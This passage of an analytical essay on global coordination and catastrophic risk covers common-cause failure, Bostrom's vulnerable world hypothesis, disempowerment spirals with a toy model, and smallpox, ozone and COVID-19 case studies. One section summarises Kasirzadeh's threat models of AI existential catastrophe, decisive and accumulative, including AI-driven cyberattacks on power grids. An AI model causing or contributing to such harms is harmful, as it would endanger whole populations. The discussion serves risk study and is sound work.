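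The more strongly the layers depend on coordination, the more their shared dependence raises the risk. If each layer failed only 40% of the time when coordination was broken and 15% of the time when it was sound, each layer's overall failure rate would still be 20%, but all three would fail together about 1.6% of the time. The chance of all three failing is also about 1.6% if resilience does not depend on coordination at all and the other two layers depend on it as strongly as in the table. This second case may be more realistic for extinction, given how many people could survive in isolation. Even in these cases, the risk is about twice what it would be if the layers were independent.

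In the example, halving the chance that coordination is broken lowers the chance of total failure from 4.4% to about 2.3%, while halving the failure rate of any one layer lowers it to 2.2%. The calculation therefore does not show that people should work on coordination before anything else, and Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend looking for whichever probability is easiest to halve. Better coordination might help against many dangers, whereas a better vaccine helps against one disease. But making a vaccine may be much easier than getting rival powers to trust one another.

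### Whether more coordination is always safer

Coordination can also raise the risk. People can coordinate to do harm, and Nick Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors call global coordination "a double edged tool", because closer cooperation may also make countries depend on one another in ways that let a failure spread.

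Bostrom nevertheless thinks some future technologies might require far more coordination than the world has ever had. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology can't be uninvented. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Nobody knew that in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

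The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially when states think their security is at stake.
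- People and states have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a drop of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis therefore also covers global catastrophes short of extinction. He regards it as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

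The remedy depends on who could misuse the technology. If almost anyone could destroy a city, threats of punishment would not stop people who are willing to die, and secrecy would fail once others made the same discovery. Governments would have to catch people while they were preparing. Bostrom imagines a world in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. If the danger is instead that states gain by striking first, monitoring citizens would help little, and a global institution would have to be able to restrain states. A technology that let individuals start a worldwide pandemic would require both monitoring and a global institution, because any state that refused to monitor its people would endanger all the others.

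Bostrom doubts that there would be time to grant these powers after such a technology appears. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that they might destroy each other, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. If a scientific paper turned out to contain an easy recipe for mass murder, governments might have only days or hours to respond.

### The danger of a permanent tyranny

Bostrom accepts that anyone with enough power to keep black balls under control could also crush political opposition. He writes that a world government would be a "single point of failure", since a group that captured it might never let people try an alternative. He also accepts that a surveillance system would make oppression more likely, even if it were built only for emergencies.

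The economist Bryan Caplan explains why such a regime might last. On the economics website Econlib (2005), he argued that totalitarian governments depend on finding successors who will carry on the system. While freer countries exist, a regime has to expose its future leaders to outside influences, which weakens their commitment to the system, or fall dangerously far behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so Caplan considered movement towards one the great political danger. On Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* adds that new technologies might let totalitarian leaders rule for longer.

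In his objection, Caplan explains why the harm from a world tyranny would last: people living under it would have no free country to flee to or copy. The case for coordination failure as a catastrophe in itself lacks an explanation of why the harm would last.

Ord's estimate for war gives a rough idea of how safe a world government would have to be. Suppose the government ended the threat of great-power war and changed nothing else, removing one chance in 60 of existential catastrophe. If permanent tyranny is as bad as any other existential catastrophe, setting up the government is worthwhile only if the chance that it would become a permanent tyranny is below one in 60. Caplan's 5% doesn't settle whether it is, because that is his estimate for the world as he expects it to develop, in which a world government may never exist. The chance of tyranny given such a government would be higher.

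Bostrom replies that a surveillance system could require several independent parties to give permission before anyone used it, and could show each official only the information needed for the task. He concedes that it is unclear whether anyone could achieve this in practice. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent frightened governments from starting a worse one in a crisis. That is a good reason to begin only if the crisis project is likely, since otherwise the careful project creates a danger that nobody would have faced.

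Bostrom's most persuasive reply is that the powers could be narrow. A global institution would need to act only where failure would devastate civilisation, and could leave everything else to states. Governments could also start with the fields that seem most dangerous, for instance by checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories or limiting DNA manufacture to a few closely monitored companies. But he warns that partial measures would protect against only some black balls. He adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone else in an emergency would also suffice, which is close to what Caplan fears. He does not say whether the benefits of such power outweigh the dangers.

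Other critics doubt that the world needs it. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. *Apocalypse Next*, from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, argues for decentralised decisions and innovation on the grounds that top-down planning is inflexible and mostly ineffective against catastrophic risks. Decentralisation works well when countries can try different responses and copy the best one, but it helps less when a mistake in one country can kill people everywhere.

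Much of this disagreement is about central power, which coordination does not always require. The countries that joined the Montreal Protocol remained independent and still protected the ozone layer. But they could tolerate a little cheating, because a small amount of illegal production did limited damage. An equally effective treaty would not be enough against a weapon that a single person could use to kill millions. So the case for a much stronger authority depends largely on whether such technologies are coming, and whether narrower controls could contain them.

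The common-cause calculation also gives a reason for caution about central power. Suppose each of the three layers had its own coordinating body, no more reliable than the shared one in the table, and each body was broken 20% of the time, independently of the others. All three layers would then fail together only 0.8% of the time. A single authority over all three layers would have to be broken no more than about 3% of the time to do as well. In practice, separate bodies would not be fully independent, because the same powerful states would fund them and sit on their councils. A war between those states could disable all the bodies at once.

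## When a danger weakens the response to itself

A danger can also break coordination that was working before it arrived. An epidemic can kill the nurses who treat it, and a war can cut the communication lines that governments could use to negotiate a truce. If harm leaves people less able to deal with its cause, the next round of harm is likely to be worse. In their April 2025 essay *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt call this loop a disempowerment spiral.

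### How a spiral works

Their main illustration is a city that organised crime gradually takes over. The gang intimidates witnesses, corrupts the police and builds a reputation that silences its opponents. Each success weakens the people who could stop the gang and makes the next success easier, so it never has to defeat the whole city at once.

A threat can damage any of the three parts of response capacity. A spy who tampers with an intelligence service's information damages its ability to understand a problem, which the essay calls reasoning capacity. A cult that persuades a member to depend on the group for money reduces the member's implementation capacity, the means to carry out a remedy. Political polarisation damages coordination capacity. Losing telecommunications would damage all three.

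In most of the cases Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt considered, the damage also weakened defences against other threats. HIV kills mainly by letting in infections that a healthy body would defeat. Similarly, a threat that destroys trust between governments could leave the world vulnerable to a second, unrelated threat, so several layers of defence can fail together.

The essay also argues that the point of no return typically comes well before the victim is destroyed. A country at war may lose so many factories that it can't replace its weapons, long before anyone conquers it. A pandemic could have several such points: first when nobody can contain the spread, later when key institutions are lost, and last when humanity dies out.

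The two authors give four reasons for thinking that most existential risks would involve something like a spiral, though they do not present them as a tight argument. Dangers from human activity seem much larger over the next century than natural ones such as asteroids. Humanity now has a fair amount of control over its surroundings. A catastrophe is presumably something people did not want, so they must have lost some of that control. And it is easier to imagine them losing it gradually than all at once.

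The third reason is the weakest. A driver who skids on ice did not want to crash, but he may have been driving as well as ever until he left the road. Likewise, a society could be at full strength and still too weak to withstand a new weapon. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt consider this in a footnote and reply that there would still probably be an early stage when people were able to manage the problem. That is plausible for an arms race, but less plausible for Bostrom's black ball if anyone could use the technology to destroy a city a week after its discovery.

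Their examples also include few threats that damaged the response but were still overcome. Influenza weakens the body that has to fight it, yet most patients recover and gain some immunity. Without a count of such cases, nobody can say how often a damaged response leads to a spiral.

### A model of threat and capacity

A small invented model shows when the loop runs away. Let T be the size of a threat and C the response capacity, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). In each period

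new T = T × (1.3 − 0.5C)

new C = C − dT

where d is the damage that one unit of threat does to capacity. If nobody can respond at all, the threat grows by 30% a period. At C = 0.6 it stays the same size, because 1.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 1. So the threat shrinks while capacity is above 0.6 and grows once capacity is below it. The table starts from T = 1 and C = 0.9 and compares a low rate of damage with a high one.

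| Period | T if d = 0.02 | C if d = 0.02 | T if d = 0.1 | C if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 1.31 | 0.06 |

With d = 0.02, the threat dies out and capacity settles at about 0.71. With d = 0.1, the threat shrinks for four periods and then grows, because capacity has fallen below 0.6. At that moment capacity is still 63% of its starting value, which is consistent with the essay's claim that the point of no return comes early.

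Anyone who measured only the threat would have felt reassured for four periods in both cases. With d = 0.03 the false calm lasts much longer, because the threat shrinks for 26 periods, to about a fifth of its original size, before it starts to grow. Untreated HIV follows a roughly similar course. The amount of virus in the blood drops sharply after the first weeks, and the patient usually feels well for years while the virus destroys cells that coordinate the immune response.

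So far the model assumes that lost capacity never comes back, which is rarely true. Hospitals train new nurses, and voters replace bad governments. Suppose capacity also regains a fraction r of whatever it has lost:

new C = C − dT + r(0.9 − C)

With d = 0.1, regaining a tenth of the loss each period delays the spiral by only one period. Regaining a quarter stops it. Capacity falls to about 0.66 and then rises, and the threat dies out. The minimum share that must be regained each period to stop the spiral is slightly above a fifth.

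With recovery, capacity that falls below 0.6 can climb back if the threat is small enough by then, so 0.6 is no longer a point of no return in itself. At C = 0.6, capacity rises if 0.3r is greater than dT. With d = 0.1 and r = 0.25, this is true for any threat smaller than 0.75.

Slow spirals are much easier to stop than fast ones. In the case with 26 periods of false calm, regaining 2% of the loss each period is enough to prevent the relapse. So a long, quiet decline ends in collapse only if a society repairs almost nothing in the meantime. That could happen if people do not notice the damage or cannot repair it.

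### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies similar reasoning to AI. She contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive kind, which most earlier writers had in mind, a superintelligent system causes one abrupt disaster. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms gradually add up until even a modest shock could cause irreversible collapse.

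She illustrates it with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", whose letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, who censor themselves. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. None of these problems would end civilisation alone. The collapse then goes as follows:

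1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI-driven manipulation, collapse.
3. Protests and riots spread. Years of disinformation have left people distrustful and divided, which hinders attempts to restore order.
4. AI systems that made small errors in normal times now make serious ones, and health care and communications suffer.
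5. Governments are too occupied with their own crises to organise a joint response.
6. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
7. So many essential systems have failed together that civilisation may never recover.

The middle of this sequence is a disempowerment spiral, in which unrest delays repairs and the delay presumably causes more unrest. Coordination fails only at the fifth step, but the distrust that contributes to the failure existed before the blackout.

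Kasirzadeh examines both hypotheses with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. She traces how a disturbance begins, spreads through connected parts, grows through feedback and pushes the whole system past a threshold. Her analysis shows that the hypotheses describe different processes. A superintelligence is a single source of disruption that reaches everything, whereas in the accumulative case different AI systems disturb different parts of society and the disturbances combine. Shutting down one dangerous system could prevent the first kind of catastrophe but not the second. She therefore recommends central control over the most advanced AI, and separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find.

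Kasirzadeh assumes the points that are most in dispute, including that the disturbances strengthen one another faster than society can dampen them and that recovery is impossible beyond some threshold. She does not say where the thresholds lie or how long the process would take, and she writes that researchers still have to build dynamic models of the feedback and check them against historical data. In terms of the model above, she describes how T and C could affect each other but has no values for d or r, and they can't be estimated from the scenario because she chose every event in it.

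In April 2025 nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Grid operators had restored almost all of the supply by the next morning, and there was no widespread unrest. But they restarted the Spanish grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco, and such help might not be available if grids failed on three continents at once.

Kasirzadeh discusses the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it does not explain why the collapse would be permanent.

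### How a connected world could fail

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025), a review in the journal *Global Sustainability*, gives some reasons why recovering from a global collapse might be hard. Survivors would have to industrialise again without the most accessible coal and oil, because earlier generations had burned it. A small and scattered population might also fall below the size at which people can cooperate well enough to survive. The review calls this latent risk, meaning risk that present actions create but that becomes active only under certain future conditions. It acknowledges that any reasoning about a world after collapse is speculative. Survivors could take metals from ruined cities, for example, which would make some things easier than they were the first time. The review concludes that it is unclear whether the world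 could recover.

Latent risk is one of four elements in their account of how human society as a whole produces catastrophic risk. The others are hazards, vulnerability and amplification. Amplification occurs when a hazard causes far more harm than its direct impact. For example, when the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the lost trade cost billions of dollars. Many of the worst hazards come from inside society, because companies and states gain from creating them. Oil companies profit from selling fuel, and governments think nuclear weapons make them safer.

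Arnscheidt and his co-authors argue that vulnerability is also increasing. Countries have become more closely connected. For example, the number of air passengers rose from two billion in 2000 to four billion in 2019. Food production relies on a few staple grains, and most people depend on technologies that no single person fully understands.

But closer connections also help the world withstand small shocks. The review borrows an image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Trade likewise lets food reach a country whose harvest has failed, but it also spreads the effects of a very large shock. So a long run of successfully handled small shocks is weak evidence that the world could handle a large one.

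The review is more useful for organising these possibilities than for judging how likely they are. It says that its framework is not a complete causal model, and that talking about "the global system" can obscure the responsibility of particular people and organisations.

### A simulation of fifty risks

In *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013), the network scientist Szymanski, with Lin and other colleagues, tried to measure how one global problem sets off another. They started from a World Economic Forum survey of over 1,000 experts, who rated how likely each of 50 risks, from water shortages to "global governance failure", was to occur within ten years. The experts also named pairs of risks that influence each other, which produced 515 links. The researchers then searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide whether each risk had been active in each month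 from 2000 to 2012, a total of 7,800 observations.

The researchers compare their model to fires in a city. A house can catch fire by itself or from a burning neighbour, and how quickly its owners rebuild it does not depend on the neighbours. Similarly, an inactive risk can start by itself or because a linked risk is active, and an active risk eventually ends. They chose the settings that best fitted the historical record and ran a million simulations.

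On average, about 14 of the 50 risks were active at any time. Severe income disparity was active 90% of the time and did the most to set off other risks. Global governance failure was among the seven most persistent risks and also spread readily to others, which gives some support to the idea that poor coordination makes other dangers worse. The model with links between risks fitted the record better than one without them, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 100 times.

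But the rankings largely reproduce the experts' opinions. In the model, a risk that the experts considered likely starts more easily, lasts longer and is triggered more easily by the risks linked to it. The four most contagious risks in the simulation were also the four that the experts had rated most likely.

The results do not support the idea of spirals. If active problems got in the way of solving other problems, a risk would end sooner when its neighbours were inactive. Szymanski and his colleagues tested for this effect, and its strength was zero in the version of their model that best fitted the record. The simulated world also has only one stable state, so after any shock it drifts back towards about 14 active risks and cannot collapse permanently. When the researchers stopped new risks from starting by themselves, chains of failures eventually died out, though a chain that began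 with a water crisis had more than a 1% chance of lasting over eight centuries.

All this is only weak evidence against spirals. The years from 2000 to 2012 contained no global catastrophe, and a record of whether a problem was active does not show whether it was getting worse. The model also leaves out new efforts to solve problems. *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2018) applies the model to the Forum's lists from 2013 to 2017 and explains that its long-run results describe what would happen if risks were "left unabated". The paper adds that, in reality, some risks drop off the list because governments and industry respond to them.

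### Whether harm makes people respond harder

Many people doubt that societies would let a spiral continue unchecked. In a comment under *Disempowerment spirals* on the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that people did not take airport security seriously before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the American government then overreacted. The reader compared a society's defences to animals that fight back when attacked, rather than to trees that anyone can chop down. On this view, the threats to fear are those sudden enough to destroy the defences all at once. Another reader warned against "sleepwalker bias", the assumption that people will walk into a disaster without reacting.

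This objection adds a term to the model. Suppose each unit of threat also prompts people to add s to their capacity. The threat then changes capacity by (s − d)T in each period. If s is greater than d, the threat strengthens the response and no spiral can begin.

The attacks of 2001 fit that description. They killed nearly 3,000 people but left Congress, the armed forces and the tax system working, and most Americans quickly agreed on who was responsible. Influenza fits it too, because it provokes a strong immune response and leaves the immune system largely undamaged. HIV does not, because it infects the cells the body needs to fight it. The objection is therefore probably right about threats that do visible harm and leave the means of response intact, but it is much less convincing about threats that destroy those means or set people against one another.

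Greater effort can also make things worse. When food prices rise sharply, governments often restrict exports to protect their own people, but Arnscheidt and colleagues note that these restrictions usually raise prices further. Each government responds vigorously, but the shortage worsens because they do not coordinate.

Bank runs have the same structure. A depositor who hears that a bank is in trouble has good reason to withdraw money at once, and if enough depositors do so, even a sound bank can fail. Around 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Federal deposit insurance began in 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year. The weakest banks were already gone, so insurance does not explain the whole drop, but it gave depositors much less reason to run.

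These cases suggest that s depends on the capacity to coordinate. Alarmed people will usually do something, but their efforts add up to a response only if they can act together. A threat that damages coordination can therefore reduce what people achieve even as they work harder.

### What decides between a spiral and recovery

With all three effects included, capacity rises when

r × (capacity lost so far) + sT > dT

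so the outcome depends on whether repair and extra effort outweigh the damage.

Some threats damage the response much more than others. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations disaster agency, describes a survey of specialists about which of 302 known hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. All 26 who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could, whereas opinion on flash floods split 38 to 39. The characteristics that the briefing lists as common to escalating hazards include the erosion of trust and cooperation and the ability to bypass established response capacity. These are expert judgements, not measurements of d, but they suggest that a war or pandemic is more likely to start a spiral than an equally deadly flood.

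Repair often relies on help from outside. Doctors can treat a patient with HIV, a national police force can rescue a city from a gang, and foreign teams can fly to an outbreak. When a threat is worldwide, there may be nobody outside it to help, so r probably falls as a threat spreads. This is the best reason to think a global spiral would be harder to stop than the familiar ones in the essay. A few isolated countries might escape the damage, but they would be too small to rebuild everyone else's institutions quickly.

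Early action helps because a small threat does less damage. In the model, a threat that starts at 0.2 with d = 0.1 reduces capacity by the same amount in each period as one that starts at 1 with d = 0.02, and both die out in the same way. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt therefore recommend spending more on noticing and containing problems while they are small.

Extra effort may still come too late if nobody knows that capacity has fallen. As another LessWrong reader observed, nobody can tell whether an organisation can do something unless it tries. A health ministry might have a good contact-tracing plan but not discover until the next epidemic that the trained staff have left. It could find out earlier by running a realistic exercise, but not by watching case numbers fall.

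## What past emergencies show, and whether coordination is declining

Almost every country had to respond to COVID-19 at about the same time, so comparing how well they did helps to show whether coordination changes the outcome of an emergency. Whether people are losing the ability to coordinate is a separate question.

### Trust and COVID-19 infections

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted each country's infection rate for factors that no government could quickly change, such as altitude, climate and national income. They then looked for links between the adjusted rates and 28 other factors, including preparedness scores, hospital beds, inequality and democracy. Testing that many factors would probably produce a link or two by chance at the usual statistical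 threshold (p below 0.05), so they used a much stricter one (p below 0.0018).

Only trust and low corruption were associated with fewer infections. The measure of trust between people was the share of World Values Survey respondents who said that most people can be trusted. The measure of trust in government combined that survey with Gallup polls. If trust caused the difference, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people would have reduced infections worldwide by an estimated 40%. Doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by 13%. The uncertainty ranges are wide, at 24–51% and 6–18%.

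Bollyky and colleagues suggest that people who trust their neighbours expect them to take precautions, which makes them more willing to take their own. Players in a stag hunt need the same assurance that others will cooperate. But an epidemic also tempts people to free-ride, because a person can go out fairly safely if their neighbours all stay at home. Vaccination gives a clearer hint of how trust might work. Among richer countries, where vaccines were easy to get, those with more trust vaccinated a larger share of their people.

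The study was not designed to establish causes, and trust may not be the only reason some countries had fewer infections. The researchers tested each factor separately, and countries with little trust also tend to have more corruption and inequality. Some of the apparent effect of trust may therefore come from corruption. Inequality is a less likely explanation, since it had no significant link with infections. Pollsters asked about trust between 2017 and 2021, so some people answered after their government had already handled the first waves well or badly. A good response may have created trust instead of resulting from it. Trust between people also accounted for only about 17% of the variation in infection rates, and trust in government for 7%.

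The study period also ends shortly before the Omicron variant, which infected a large part of humanity within months. Many countries that had kept infections low had huge outbreaks during that wave, but their earlier success still saved lives because most of their people were vaccinated by then.

All of this concerns people within a country. It says little about whether governments that trusted one another would have done better.

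### Why preparedness scores predicted so little

Before the pandemic, experts had tried to score how ready each country was. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in 2019, but the United States went on to report more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. The Joint External Evaluation also produces a score, based on an assessment of a country's laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency plans by outside experts and the country's own officials. Bollyky and colleagues found no meaningful link between either score and infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low but did well on both outcomes.

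Perhaps the scores missed coordination. They mostly cover a country's ability to detect a disease and the means it has to fight it, and Bollyky and colleagues think they fail to account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. Brazil may be an example. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) cites specialists who think that President Jair Bolsonaro's denialism and conflicts with health authorities made the country's advice on prevention less consistent. But Brazil also ran short of test supplies and laboratory capacity, so politics was only part of the problem.

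There are also more mundane explanations. The evaluations exist to help governments find gaps, not to predict how a particular pandemic would go. Well-prepared countries may also look worse because they count more of their infections and deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted their figures for undercounting, but the adjustment depends heavily on a statistical model where a country keeps few records of deaths, so the low estimates for Burundi are probably much less reliable than those for Iceland.

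The scores' failure is a good reason to distrust them, but it is weaker evidence that coordination was the missing factor, because a bad measure of laboratories would also fail to predict anything.

### The wait for vaccines in poorer countries

Vaccine deliveries are better evidence of coordination between states. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018, compared deliveries in two emergencies in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026). COVID-19 vaccines took 17 months to reach low-income countries, and mpox vaccines took almost two years from the start of the outbreak. The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026) gives the mpox figure in the Board's full report as 24 to 27 months.

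Comparing the total waits for vaccines makes the mpox response look better than it was. Scientists took about a year to develop a COVID-19 vaccine, and poor countries then waited roughly five more months. American regulators had approved an mpox vaccine in 2019, three years before the disease spread around the world. Nearly all of the two-year wait for it therefore came from delays in buying, approving and delivering an existing vaccine.

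The Board blamed export restrictions, advance purchases by rich countries, late financing and the concentration of factories in a few places. Most of these are coordination problems. A government that buys early or bans exports protects its own people, but if every producing country does so, the vaccine goes to people at low risk while the disease spreads elsewhere. The lack of factories is a different kind of problem, because an agreement to share doses does not increase the number made.

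Two outbreaks are too few to show whether willingness to share has really declined. Mpox killed far fewer people than COVID-19 and frightened rich countries much less, so their governments had less reason to hurry. That could explain some or all of the difference between the two figures.

### How Cold War rivals eradicated smallpox

States that distrust one another have sometimes cooperated well. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, that its members eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union offered vaccine, but for several years the campaign had little money and made slow progress. WHO launched a more intensive campaign in 1967 under an American, Donald Henderson. Smallpox was then infecting at least ten million people a year and killing about two million. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine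 over the course of the campaign, and the United States provided money and specialists, especially in West Africa.

The smallpox eradication campaign originally planned to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in every affected country. In late 1966 a team in eastern Nigeria ran short of vaccine, so it searched for outbreaks and vaccinated only the people around each case. This stopped the disease there with far fewer doses, and the campaign made it a central method elsewhere. The method also required less cooperation, because health workers had to persuade only the people near an outbreak instead of nearly everyone.

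War delayed the eradication of smallpox but did not prevent it. East Pakistan had stopped the spread of the disease in 1970, but after it became independent as Bangladesh in the war of 1971, refugees returning from camps in India brought the virus back. Eliminating it again took until 1975. The last naturally acquired case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Health workers kept searching for cases for at least two more years, offering rewards to anyone who reported one, and international commissions checked the results. The World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

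Superpower rivalry did so little damage to the smallpox campaign because neither side lost anything when the other succeeded. In the late 1960s the United States was spending about $150 million a year, mainly on routine vaccination, to protect itself from a disease it no longer had. International contributions to the eradication campaign from 1967 totalled about $100 million, so eradication was worth paying for to a rich country even if others gave little. Cooperation also stayed narrow. According to former officials of its weapons programme, the Soviet Union secretly grew smallpox virus as a weapon while it was donating vaccine.

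Smallpox was unusually easy to fight. It had no animal host, nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, and one dose of a cheap vaccine gave long protection. Malaria had none of these advantages. WHO's 1955–1969 campaign to eradicate malaria was well coordinated and had strong American support, but its tools were inadequate, and WHO gave up after mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides and parasites to drugs.

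### How states saved the ozone layer

Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would break down the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, in which industrial countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century.

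At that point scientists had not yet established that CFCs were causing the hole. Governments dealt with the uncertainty by agreeing to modest cuts and regular reviews of the evidence. As the evidence grew stronger, they tightened the cuts, and in 1992 they agreed that industrial countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. China and India stayed out at first and joined only after the richer members agreed to set up a fund to pay for the phase-out.

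Treaty members could also detect cheating without relying on government reports. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

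Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level in the 2060s. In 2009, NASA scientists simulated what would have happened if production of these chemicals had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Some countries would surely have cut back without a treaty, as the United States did in 1978 when it banned most CFC spray cans, so the loss without one might have been smaller. Even so, this is much better evidence than the correlation between trust and infections, because scientists can use atmospheric chemistry to calculate what the chemicals would have done.

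Protecting the ozone layer was easier because relatively few companies made CFCs, and the largest expected to sell the substitutes. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions has been much harder, partly because nearly every industry produces them.

### What the successes had in common

The five things that help separate parties act together were present to very different degrees in these cases.

| | Smallpox | Ozone layer | COVID-19 vaccines |
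|---|---|---|---|
| Shared picture | Strong | Incomplete in 1987, strong soon after | Agreement on the need for vaccines, but not on who should get them first |
| Communication | Regular case reports through WHO | Regular meetings and scientific reviews | Frequent, but many purchase contracts were secret |
| Credible promises | Donors supplied vaccine from early on | Dated targets, plus a fund | Many donated doses came late |
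| Verification | Searches and international commissions | Reported production and air samples | Weak |
| Enforcement between states | Almost none | Trade restrictions | None |

The smallpox campaign could do without enforcement because no government wanted to keep the disease. Vaccine sharing was closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a government could protect more of its own people by refusing to share. Sharing therefore needed penalties or payments, and there were too few of either.

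The efforts to eradicate smallpox and protect the ozone layer show that states can act together during intense rivalry, and that this can prevent enormous harm. Present tension between great powers therefore does not by itself prove that they have lost the ability. Both are famous because they succeeded, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such efforts succeed.

### What three risk reports measured in 2026

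Three international reports published in 2026 are often relevant to claims that cooperation is declining, but only one of them relies much on measurements.

*A World on the Edge*, published in May by the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), examines six international health emergencies, from Ebola in West Africa to mpox, and their effects on health, economies and societies. The Board uses 90 indicators of risk, preparedness and impact, and in 2026 it concentrated on impact. It concluded that the world is not safer from pandemics than it was a decade ago, because growing risks have outpaced investment. Development aid for health has dropped to its 2009 level.

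According to The Week, WHO detected almost twice as many health emergencies in 2024 as in 2015, but part of that increase may come from better detection, which would be an improvement. The Board found that by 2024 important indicators of trust, polarisation, civil liberties and democracy had not returned to their levels before COVID-19. This is closer to evidence of decline because it compares the same things at different times. It also fits the idea that an emergency can damage the capacity to handle the next one. But a slow recovery after four years doesn't prove a lasting loss, and trust is only one influence on whether people cooperate.

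The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January, draws on a survey of over 1,300 people in business, government, universities and other organisations, conducted between 12 August and 22 September 2025. When asked which of 33 risks was most likely to set off a global crisis in 2026, 18% of respondents chose geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of trade, finance and technology as weapons, and 14% chose state-based armed conflict, which includes civil wars. The Forum writes in the executive summary, reprinted in MHL News' *Global Risks in 2026*, that "multilateralism is in retreat".

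The survey can't establish that. If each respondent picks one risk, the shares always add up to 100%, so geoeconomic confrontation could climb the ranking even in a year when every risk fell. The respondents also come largely from the Forum's network and may react to the same headlines. In the Forum's report of January 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading, infectious diseases ranked only tenth by impact and did not make the top ten by likelihood.

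The UN Global Risk Report of September 2026 also rests on a survey, in which about 1,300 respondents assessed 28 risks. Its sample is about the same size as the Forum's, but the two lists of risks differ, so agreement between their rankings would need careful interpretation. Both surveys record opinions. If informed people across the world believe that governments no longer keep their promises, that belief may itself make cooperation harder, but it would not show how well governments could act together if they had to.

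### Agreements on health

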